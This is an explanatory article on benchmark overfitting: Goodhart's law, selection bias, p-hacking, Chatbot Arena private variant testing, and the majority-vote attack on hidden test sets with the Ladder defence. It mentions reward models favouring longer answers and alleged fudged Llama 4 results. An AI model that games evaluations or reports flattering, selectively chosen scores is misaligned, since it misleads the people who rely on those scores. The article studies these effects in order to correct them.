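# Overfitting to scientific benchmarks: Goodhart's law, tuned experiments and the loss of generalisation

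## Benchmarks, proxies and generalisation

In statistics, a model overfits when it matches chance patterns in its training data and then performs poorly on other data. Researchers also use the word more loosely for work that meets some standard of success but is good for little else, such as a classifier that tops a ranking but fails in a clinic, or an experiment that works in only one laboratory. This looser sense covers several mechanisms, which differ considerably in how large their effects are and in what reduces them.

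A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they want to know or improve. Test scores, statistically significant results and agreement with an accepted value are all proxies. The ability or property that a score stands for, such as "reasoning", is the *construct*. *Generalisation* means that a result holds beyond the data or setting it came from. A result may hold for new data of the same kind but not in a different setting. For example, a program that reads X-rays may do just as well on next year's patients at the same hospital but much worse at a hospital with other scanners.

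### Training data, test data and the case for trusting a score

A *benchmark* is a dataset and a metric that researchers in a field share to score and rank methods. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes the procedure in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, do anything they like with the training set, and compete to rank highest on the test set. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A model is trained on the 60,000 images with their correct labels, then labels the 10,000 it has not seen, and the metric is the share it gets wrong. Yann LeCun, one of the creators of MNIST, kept an informal ranking on his website for several years. *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, reproduces a snapshot from February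 1999, with error rates from 12% for a simple linear method down to 0.7% for the best neural network.

The practice owes a lot to a funding problem. By the mid-1980s, American agencies had become wary of AI research because researchers had often promised more than they delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA (the US defence research agency), proposed stricter evaluation to overcome this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would assemble shared speech datasets, and Wayne would judge his programme by performance on them. One result was TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences already divided into training and test data.

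The split matters because a program that simply memorised its training examples would make no errors on them. A lecture at ISTA, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, accordingly treats a report of the training error as misleading at best. What one wants is the error rate over the whole population of cases, $L_D$, where $D$ is the distribution that the examples come from. Nobody can compute it, since nobody knows $D$. The test error $L_S$, the share of mistakes on a sample $S$ of $n$ test examples, is an estimate of it. If the builders finished the model without using $S$, each test example works like an independent toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability $L_D$, and a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far the estimate is likely to stray:

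$$P\big(|L_S - L_D| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For $n$ = 10,000 and a discrepancy of two percentage points, the right-hand side is about 0.0007. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, use a tighter calculation and put the 95% margin for 10,000 images at one percentage point or less. The formula does not include the model's size or the way it learned, so the guarantee covers even a method that nobody understands. This is why people trusted scores on unseen data so much.

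The inequality holds only if the model is independent of the test set and later cases come from the same $D$. Statisticians advised keeping the test set locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet for everyone to use, as Hardt's essay recounts. Independence is easy to lose without noticing. According to a post on a Google blog, it ends when a team changes its model in response to a score on the held-out data. The inequality also concerns only the metric, so it doesn't show whether the metric captures the construct.

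### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks that wanted to control inflation began to use the quantity of money as an intermediate target. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that had become targets. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" in order to control something. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), published on a central-banking blog, he describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. The conference paper, reprinted in Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*,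 is about Britain's troubled experience after a change of monetary policy in 1971.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had much the same idea at about the same time, and arguably earlier. Campbell (1976), *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, first presented in an earlier version in 1974, argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more its use will distort the process it is meant to monitor. The journal reprint, Campbell (2011), describes a case from the schools of Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. Their fee depended on each pupil's gain in test scores, and they turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. Campbell, who admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, thought such tests may well be valuable indicators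 when teachers aim at general competence, but lose this value when the score becomes the goal of the teaching.

The wording that most people now quote comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence is catchier than Goodhart's but probably too strong, since Goodhart claimed only a tendency. Researchers still have to measure whether a given proxy has lost its link with the goal, and how much of it.

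### Four ways for a proxy and a goal to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. They consider someone who cannot observe the true goal $G$ and therefore keeps only the options whose proxy value $M$ exceeds a threshold.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest of the four. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, $M = G + \text{noise}$, so selecting for high $M$ also selects for lucky noise. If goal and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, an option that scores 10 points above average is expected to be only 5 points better than average. A laboratory that screens twenty drug candidates with a noisy test and advances the top scorer should expect a weaker result when it repeats the test. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates it the easiest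 of the four to beat, by using Bayes' rule. Both can be right, because a laboratory can correct its estimate for the noise and still not know which candidate was really the best. Some of what Goodhart saw may have been regressional. The central banks chose the measure of money with the steadiest record, and part of that steadiness was presumably luck, which would not last. That would explain why the chosen measures fell back towards the others, but not why they should do worse than the others.

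In *extremal* Goodhart, selecting for extreme values of a proxy leads to a region where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A chemist might fit a formula for binding strength to ordinary molecules, then search millions of structures for the highest predicted value. The top-scoring molecule will probably be unlike any used to fit the formula. The formula may fail there because it was a simplification that was good enough in the middle of the range, or because the actual relationship changes at the edge. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits.

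*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention, whereas the previous two require only selection. Suppose that papers with long methods sections replicate more often because careful laboratories write them. If a journal then requires every author to write a long methods section, the sections will get longer but the research won't become more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same structure in the training of language models, where a proxy that has learned to associate length with quality can reward answers that are longer but no better.

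*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals, such as the Texarkana contractors, or researchers who split one study into three papers because they know hiring committees count papers. The second party can work through any of the other mechanisms, and in practice the four often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant offer definitions and toy models, but no data on how common each variant is. Their scheme therefore helps diagnose a case but gives no reason to expect one.

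El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, under which optimising the proxy further becomes useless for the goal, from a strong version, under which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the distribution of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, especially its tail. When very large discrepancies are not rare enough, the options with the highest proxy scores can be the ones with the largest errors.

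### Three gaps between a score and the quality wanted

Goodhart's law concerns what happens to a proxy under pressure. For a benchmark score it helps to have some bookkeeping as well, because the score can be wrong in several places at once. Let $R$ be the reported score, $F$ the score the same model would get on average on fresh data of the same kind, $U$ its average score on data from the setting of use, and $Q$ the quality one actually wants, on the same scale. Then

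$$R - Q = \underbrace{(R - F)}_{\text{fresh-data gap}} + \underbrace{(F - U)}_{\text{setting gap}} + \underbrace{(U - Q)}_{\text{construct gap}}$$

The fresh-data gap and the setting gap come from Recht and colleagues, who repeated the original procedures for building two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and scored existing models on the new images. With $S'$ for the new test set and $D'$ for the distribution behind it, they wrote the difference between the old and the new error as

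$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

$L_S - L_D$ is their "adaptivity gap". It grows when people tune a model to the particular test set, and it becomes the fresh-data gap when one counts right answers instead of errors. $L_D - L_{D'}$ is their "distribution gap", the effect of a systematic difference between the two sources of data, and it corresponds to the setting gap. They tried to keep $D'$ as close to $D$ as they could, but accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points, and they thought the distribution gap was the more likely cause. A real setting of use may differ from $D$ much more. The remaining term is the random error of a finite new test set. It is absent above because $F$ and $U$ are averages over whole populations, but it returns when someone estimates them from a sample. The construct gap has no counterpart in their decomposition.

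An example with invented numbers: a model gets 90% of the problems right on a benchmark of mathematical word problems. The people who wrote the benchmark then write a fresh batch to the same instructions, and the model gets 86%. On the problems that pupils bring to a tutoring service, it gets 78%. Finally, experts read its working on the pupils' problems and judge that in 70% of all cases it reached the right answer by valid reasoning; in the other 8% it was right for a bad reason. So

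$$90 - 70 = (90 - 86) + (86 - 78) + (78 - 70) = 4 + 8 + 8$$

The last subtraction works only because the experts also reported a percentage of problems. If they had given the model "7 out of 10 for reasoning", subtracting 70 from 78 would be meaningless because the two numbers would not share a scale. Most judgements of quality are not expressed as percentages of the same items, so this subtraction is usually not possible.

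The equation holds for any numbers, because $F$ and $U$ cancel, so it explains nothing by itself. Any of the gaps can be negative (the pupils' problems might have been easier). The split also depends on the order of the steps. If the experts had read the model's working on the original benchmark, they might have found a construct gap of 3 points or of 15. The equation does show that a remedy for one gap can leave the others unchanged. For example, a secret set of new problems would have lowered the reported 90 only to about 86.

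People often confuse the fresh-data gap with the setting gap. Contamination (test items in a model's training data) widens the fresh-data gap, and newly written items would expose it. A shift in the kind of data widens the setting gap, which new items of the old kind would not reveal. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical position paper, treats contamination as an extreme case of a general problem, that a fixed sample cannot show how a model will perform once the distribution shifts. That problem is real, but it concerns the setting gap, so contamination is not a case of it.

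### A field as an optimiser

A field can overfit a benchmark even when every researcher is honest. Suppose a hundred teams each try one idea on a shared test set and report their scores truthfully. Conferences favour the ideas that scored well, other teams copy and vary them, and the next hundred attempts start from there. After ten rounds, the methods in use have been selected through a thousand trials on the test set, even though nobody has trained a model on it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe evolutionary selection as a form of selection pressure in which each generation descends from the options kept in the previous round. A field that publishes and copies what scores well is an optimiser in this sense.

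Researchers can also repeat the cycle of testing and tuning quickly. *Datasets* quotes Kenneth Church's recollection that researchers in Wayne's speech programme at first objected to being tested twice a year but came to evaluate themselves every hour. Hardt's essay cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with evaluations on CIFAR-10, which excludes the many unpublished runs behind each paper.

Church called the hourly testing "hill climbing" and regarded it as a benefit. He had a point, because copying what scores well spreads good methods along with lucky ones. In Hardt's reading of the evidence from image benchmarks, rankings of models carry over to other datasets surprisingly well, while the absolute scores do not. Both findings can hold because the difference between two models' reported scores equals the difference in their quality plus the difference between their total gaps. If both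 models lose about 20 points on the way from $R$ to $Q$, the better one still has the higher reported score. That is enough for a researcher choosing between two methods, but a hospital that needs to know how often a program will be wrong needs accurate absolute scores.

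## Reporting the best of many results

A researcher who tries several versions of something and reports the best one will usually report too high a number, even if every measurement was honest. This upward bias from picking the best of several noisy results is called the *selection effect*. It is a form of regressional Goodhart, and it widens the fresh-data gap $R - F$.

### How large the bias is

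Suppose a team scores twenty models on the same 1,000 test items, and each model would get exactly 80% right over the whole population of cases. One model's score then has a standard error of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126$$

or 1.26 percentage points. With this many items the errors are close to normal, so model $i$ scores $0.8 + \sigma Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is a standard normal variable. If the errors are independent, the chance that all $k$ of the $Z_i$ stay below some value $z$ is $\Phi(z)^k$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest one, and its mean is

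$$a_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, k \, \varphi(z) \, \Phi(z)^{k-1} \, dz$$

with $\varphi$ the normal density. For twenty models $a_{20} \approx 1.87$, so the best score should come out at about 80 + 1.87 × 1.26 = 82.4%. On fresh items the same model should get 80%.

The factor $a_k$ grows slowly. Picking the better of two models adds 0.7 points and picking the best of a thousand adds 4.1. Quadrupling the number of test items halves the bias.

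Real models tend to fail on the same items, which makes the bias smaller. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, one can split each error into a shared part and a private part, $Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,S + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_i$. The shared part $S$ moves all twenty scores up or down together, so choosing among them gains nothing from it, and the bias falls to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,a_k$. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, start from an earlier finding that leading ImageNet models agree on 85% of images, at an average accuracy of 75.6%, and put $\rho$ at 0.36. That would bring the best of the twenty down to 81.9%. (Their own formula seems to give about 0.59 for those inputs, which would make it 81.5%.)

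They also simulated 1,000 classifiers with a true accuracy of 90% and a test set of 3,000 items. The expected top score was 91.7% with independent errors and 91.4% with correlated ones. But the correlation nearly doubled the standard deviation of the top score, because an easy test set raises every classifier's score. When the classifiers also differed in quality, the expected top score was only 91.0%, since weak classifiers rarely get the top score by luck.

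Inflated records can also hide real progress. In the simulation with independent errors, a newcomer with a true accuracy of about 91.1% would be clearly better than the whole field, but Møllersen and Holsbø give it only a 10% chance of matching the expected top score. In a contest on predicting obesity risk, with 3,558 teams and 13,840 test cases, the winner scored 91.2%, and they estimate that the best classifier's true accuracy was about 90.5%. So the bias can be modest even with thousands of entrants, if the test set is large. This bias arises even if no one learns from earlier scores, and adjusting a model to feedback between submissions adds a separate bias.

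### p-hacking and forking paths

In laboratory experiments the noisy score is often a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. By convention a result counts as significant when p is below 0.05, so a test of a non-existent effect gives a false positive 5% of the time. If someone runs twenty independent tests of non-existent effects and reports the best result, that result is a false positive 64% of the time.

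Few researchers run twenty separate experiments, but most have *researcher degrees of freedom*, the choices of data, measure and analysis still open once they have set the question. Using these choices to reach significance is called *p-hacking*. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated it. They drew 15,000 sets of random data with no effect in them, starting from 20 observations per condition, and counted how often a researcher who used some of these choices would get a significant result.

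| Liberty | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Measure two correlated outcomes; report either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions; drop one or keep all | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

The four liberties, each of which looks harmless alone, together raise the false-positive rate by far more than the sum of their separate increases, because a researcher can try each outcome with each set of conditions, with and without gender in the analysis, and before and after adding participants. Simmons and his colleagues also used such choices in a real experiment to produce the result that students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than students who had heard another song.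 The simulation does not measure how many researchers take all four liberties, so 60.7% is not an estimate of the share of false findings in psychology.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that the problem arises even when a researcher runs only one analysis. One of their examples is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics problem when it is worded in terms of health care or the military. Suppose the researcher sees a difference among men in the data, thinks of a sensible reason for it and tests for that difference. With other data, the difference might have appeared among women or in the whole sample, and the researcher would have tested for that instead, also with a sensible reason. A p-value describes how often chance would produce a result this strong, so the calculation has to include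 the tests the researcher would have run if the data had been different.

Gelman and Loken's argument is harder to act on than the one about p-hacking. Nobody can count the analyses that researchers would have chosen if their data had been different, so nobody can compute the right correction. A critic can also imagine such alternatives in almost any study. The argument removes the assurance a p-value was supposed to give, but it doesn't show that a particular finding is false.

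A related habit is HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", in which researchers present a hypothesis they formed from the data as one they had from the start. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, point out that this changes only the interpretation, not the outcome or the analysis. A HARKed paper can therefore report an accurate score with a worthless explanation. Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, describe a machine learning version that they jokingly call "grad student descent". Students modify a model by trial and error until it slightly beats the previous record, and then somebody writes a theory of why it works. They argue from experience and do not measure how common this is.

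### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into ratings, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased variants there and published the score of only one. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the period before its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and 10 to Google. Several of the researchers acknowledge that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

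To show how much this could raise a score, they secretly entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. They also ran a simulation, but the paper reports its results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants and, in a summary box, about 100 points from testing 10.

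LMArena, the company behind the leaderboard, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and noted that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with sampling noise, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best variant.

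LMArena seems right that the pure selection effect is small, though 10 or 20 points can still move a model several places. The margins of about 20 points on the identical copies imply a standard error of roughly 11 points. Two identical models should then differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. By the formula for $a_k$, the best of 27 identical variants should gain about 21 points. With 3,000 votes each, the noise would be smaller and the gain closer to LMArena's figure. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would need a spread of about 27 points between them, which is more than noise would produce at these vote counts. Most of that gain would have to come from variants that voters really do prefer.

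LMArena's first reply, that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, was weaker. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this misses the main point, since the company can see all the private scores before deciding which model to release. Fresh voting after release does answer the objection, because new votes carry no selection bias. If the old votes stay in the average, adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones halves the bias. The leaderboard policy that LMArena (2025) published in September lets every provider test several variants and marks a score as preliminary until enough votes have come in after release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more. They wanted every private score published, with no retraction, and a cap of perhaps three variants at a time. Publishing every score would let readers see $k$ and make the correction themselves.

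Llama 4 also drew a cruder complaint. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could then be true of some model even though no single model achieved them all. LeCun said he had almost nothing to do with the project, so his account is not first-hand.

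### Choosing the datasets

Researchers can also choose which datasets to test on. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper on a large public collection of time-series datasets, parodies this practice with a "new method" that throws away the first quarter of every series and then applies the standard technique. The method clearly beats the baseline on each of twenty hand-picked datasets. Results on the full archive show that it is a bad idea, but a reader who saw only the twenty could not tell.

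Luis Roque and colleagues studied the same problem with serious forecasting methods in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024). By choosing which four datasets to report, they could make 46% of the methods they compared look like the best, and 77% look like one of the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%. They use "cherry-picking" for both deliberate and accidental selection, because a researcher who picks a few familiar datasets for convenience may get the same distorted results.

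The effect is weaker, but still present, where a field has agreed on a fixed set of tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) compared the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first.

Unlike the twenty equal models, a method that wins on four chosen datasets may really be better on those four, in which case it would win again on fresh data from the same sources. The false claim is that it is better in general. Choosing the datasets therefore mostly widens the setting gap, which a larger test set would not reduce.

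### Seeds, prompts and software

The same model can score differently each time it is run on the same dataset, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports running each of nine models 20 times, changing only the seed. Scores varied by up to 15% on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and by up to 13% on the 40 problems of AMC'23. One more correct answer out of 30 raises a score by over 3 points, so much of the apparent progress on such a small test could be luck.

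Training has seeds too, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the spread between training runs that differed only in the seed was roughly twice the sampling error that people usually quote. By the formula above, doubling the noise doubles the gain from reporting the best run. Gundersen and colleagues cite an extreme case in which 16 identical training runs gave accuracies from 9% to 99%. A lucky training run may produce a better model, which a company could reasonably ship. But the lucky run isn't evidence that the training method is better, which is what a research paper usually claims.

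*Why benchmarking is hard*, a post by staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, goes through the choices involved in setting up a benchmark run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures (the setting for how random the output is). With so few questions, this spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* repeats the range without that qualification.

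The choice of *scaffold*, the program that gives a model tools and runs its commands, matters more. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, changing the scaffold moved the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The choice of provider, the company that hosts an open model, can matter more still. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder's reading of Epoch AI's chart. Much of that gap comes from cut-off answers and refused connections, which Epoch AI counted as wrong in this test, so it reflects faulty service more than a difference in ability.

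All this gives developers plenty of room to choose a flattering number, but the evidence on whether they do so is fairly reassuring for GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading models with its own runs, and none differed significantly. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, each comparison could have missed a gap of 4 points or more. The average across the eight models is more precise, with published scores 0.7 points higher and a standard error of roughly one point. Large inflation on this benchmark is therefore unlikely, but the comparison doesn't test the effect of scaffolds, which GPQA Diamond does not need.

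### When the relationship itself changes

A result can shrink on later data for reasons other than selection. The clearest example of separating selection from other causes comes from finance. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff collected 97 variables that published studies had found to predict share returns. For each variable, they built a portfolio that buys the shares with high predicted returns and sells those with low ones. They compared its return in the original study's data with its return in two later periods, one before the study was published and one after.

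Between the end of the original data and publication, returns were 26% lower than in the study. Few investors could have known about the variable yet, so most of this drop is what one would expect if researchers had picked lucky predictors. McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper limit on the selection effect, since some investors may have heard of the work early. After publication, returns were 58% lower than in the study. They attribute the additional 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the research, which pushed prices towards their proper level.

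If a predictor earned 10% a year in the original study, about 7.4% would have remained on unseen data and 4.2% after publication. The first drop occurs because the original estimate was too high. The second is a real change in the market, closer to what Goodhart saw with the money supply, and could happen even if the original study was honest and involved no selection. This division assumes that nothing else lowered returns over the same years. McLean and Pontiff's explanation has some support, because returns were higher in shares that are risky or hard to trade, where acting on the research costs more.

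### Preregistration and registered reports

The direct defence against selective reporting is *preregistration*, in which researchers deposit a dated plan stating their hypothesis, sample size and analysis before they see the results. This prevents them from choosing an analysis to suit the results, at least if the plan is detailed and readers check it. A journal can still reject the study because it found no effect. A *registered report* prevents this as well, because reviewers assess the plan and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the outcome.

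In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The data supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

A simple calculation suggests that 96% cannot be the real success rate. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study met the common target of an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, which many miss, only 80% of results would be positive. The 44% rate for registered reports is harder to interpret because researchers chose which studies to submit in that format. Many were replications, perhaps of findings that people already doubted, so part of the gap may reflect differences in the hypotheses tested. A lower share of positive results also doesn't make each result correct, since a small registered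 study can easily miss a real effect.

Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that we learn little from testing a vague theory, and that registering the test in advance does not fix the theory. Other critics worry that fixed plans discourage exploration, where many discoveries start. Researchers can still explore under preregistration, provided they label what they find that way, and a second study can then test it.

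Machine learning has barely tried any of this. In 2019, Gencoglu and colleagues proposed a results-blind review for deep learning, in which reviewers accept a hypothesis and an experimental design before anyone runs the experiments. They conceded that it would not suit every paper, mostly because good reviewers are scarce. By 2023, Gundersen and colleagues could name one journal in the field that had introduced registered reports, *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*. Adoption may be slow partly because a training run is often short enough to repeat the same afternoon, so a researcher can easily finish the experiments first and write the plan afterwards.

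## How repeated scores reveal a hidden test set

The calculations for the selection effect assumed that every candidate existed before anyone scored it, but most teams submit a model, look at the score, change something and submit again. Researchers call this *adaptive data analysis*, because each choice depends on earlier results from the same data. It can cause *adaptive overfitting*, the part of the fresh-data gap $R - F$ that comes from reacting to earlier scores. Adaptive overfitting can be far larger than the selection effect, even if the organisers never show anyone a test item.

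### Why the usual error bound fails

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of a single score. Suppose a team fixes $k$ models before anyone draws the test set. The chance that at least one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is then at most $k$ times the limit for one model, as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out:

$$P\big(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon\big) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

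Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives an error that grows only as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. On a test of 1,000 items, the 95% margin is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 7.3 for a thousand models and 9.4 for a million.

Now suppose the team chooses its second model after seeing the first score. It changes how the model handles blurred images and keeps the change because the score rises by 0.3 percentage points. On 1,000 items, that is three more correct answers, perhaps on items that happen to suit the change. The choice of model now depends on which items are in the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the model's score.

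The bound holds again if $k$, the number of submissions, is replaced by the number of models that the team might have submitted. A test of 1,000 items has 1,001 possible scores. If the team follows a fixed rule for reacting to scores, there are up to 1,001 candidates for its second model, 1,001² for its third and 1,001⁹ for its tenth. This is Gelman and Loken's problem of forking paths, but here the paths can be counted because the number of possible scores is finite. The margin for ten submissions widens from 5.5 points to 18. For a thousand submissions it exceeds 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the margin now grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

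That is an upper limit, and a team that made sensible changes might stay far below it. But an attacker can produce an error that grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt's attack needs no knowledge of the subject. For example, a test might have 1,000 yes/no questions whose correct answers are set by coin tosses, so nobody can score above 50% except by luck. The attacker fills in 1,000 answer sheets at random, submits them and notes the scores. If a sheet scores below half, the attacker changes every yes to no and every no to yes. The final submission gives the most common answer to each question across the resulting sheets.

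A random sheet has 500 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000}/2 \approx 15.8$. The average distance from 500, in either direction, is $15.8 \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 12.6$. Flipping turns a sheet with 490 right answers into one with 510, so after the flips the average sheet has about 512.6 right answers. Each answer is therefore right with probability 0.5126.

This edge of 1.3 points is tiny, but the sheets are independent of one another, so voting amplifies it. On one question, the number of sheets with the right answer averages 512.6, again with a standard deviation of 15.8. The majority is wrong only if this number falls below 500, which is 12.6/15.8 ≈ 0.80 standard deviations below the average. The vote is therefore right with probability $\Phi(0.80) \approx 0.79$. For $k$ sheets and $n$ questions the same steps give

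$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

where the last form holds when $k$ is much smaller than $n$.

An answer sheet covers only the questions on the test, so measuring accuracy on fresh data requires replacing each sheet with a random rule that answers yes or no to any question. Hardt (2017) uses such rules in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, and his code includes the flipping step. On a new question, the rules' answers are unrelated to the correct one, so their majority is right half the time. The final model scores 79% on the test and 50% on fresh data. In Blum and Hardt's original version, the attacker discards the low-scoring sheets instead of flipping them, which leaves about 500 sheets to vote and gives an accuracy of about 71% on the test.

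The table compares the vote with reporting the best of the random sheets, using the factor $a_k$ from the selection effect. Every entry would be 50% on fresh data.

| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 56.1% | 99% |

With ten submissions, selection and the vote hardly differ. With a thousand, selection alone adds 5 points and the vote adds 29, even though the attacker uses the scores only once, to put together the final sheet.

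A more obvious attack is to change one answer at a time and watch whether the score goes up or down, which would reveal the whole answer key after about 1,000 submissions. But this requires detecting changes of 0.1 points, so a little random noise in the scores would prevent it. The majority vote tolerates more noise. Blum and Hardt state that its gain still grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$ if every reported score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$, about 3 points on 1,000 questions. Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests, rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to prevent either attack.

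Kaggle's main protection is to split the test set. Competitors see their scores on one part during the contest, and the other part decides the final ranking. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but only about chance on the other 8,000. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends ranking contestants only on test examples for which they never received a score. This protects the final ranking, but competitors still see misleading scores during the contest. It also does little for a benchmark that a field uses for years, because there is no final day for scoring entries on the second part.

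### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own defence gives competitors less information. It starts from a weaker aim than accuracy on every submission. A leaderboard mainly needs to show the best result so far, so they ask only that the reported best stay close to the true error rate of the best model submitted up to that point. Their method, the *Ladder*, works on error rates, and the organiser chooses a margin $\eta$ in advance:

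1. The organiser computes the error rate of the new submission on the hidden test set.
2. If it is lower than the best reported so far by more than $\eta$, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, and it becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best and says nothing about the new submission.

An attacker using majority vote gains little from this. Among 1,000 random sheets, only about seven on average will set a new record, even if no margin is required. The attacker therefore has about seven useful sheets to combine instead of 1,000.

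The general guarantee comes from counting paths again. An error rate can fall by $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times, so one can write down the whole history of the contest by listing when the reported number changed and what it changed to. With 1,000 submissions and a margin of 2.5 points, Blum and Hardt's formula allows about 730 bits for this. A thousand exact scores on a test of 100,000 items could take about 16,600. Fewer possible histories mean fewer models that anyone could have submitted in response, and the usual bound applies to all of them at once. For a well-chosen margin, the error of the reported best is, with high probability, at most of order

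$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

whatever the competitors do. The number of submissions now matters only through its logarithm. The price is the exponent of 1/3. Ignoring the logarithm, an organiser has to make the test set eight times larger to halve the error, whereas with fixed models four times is enough.

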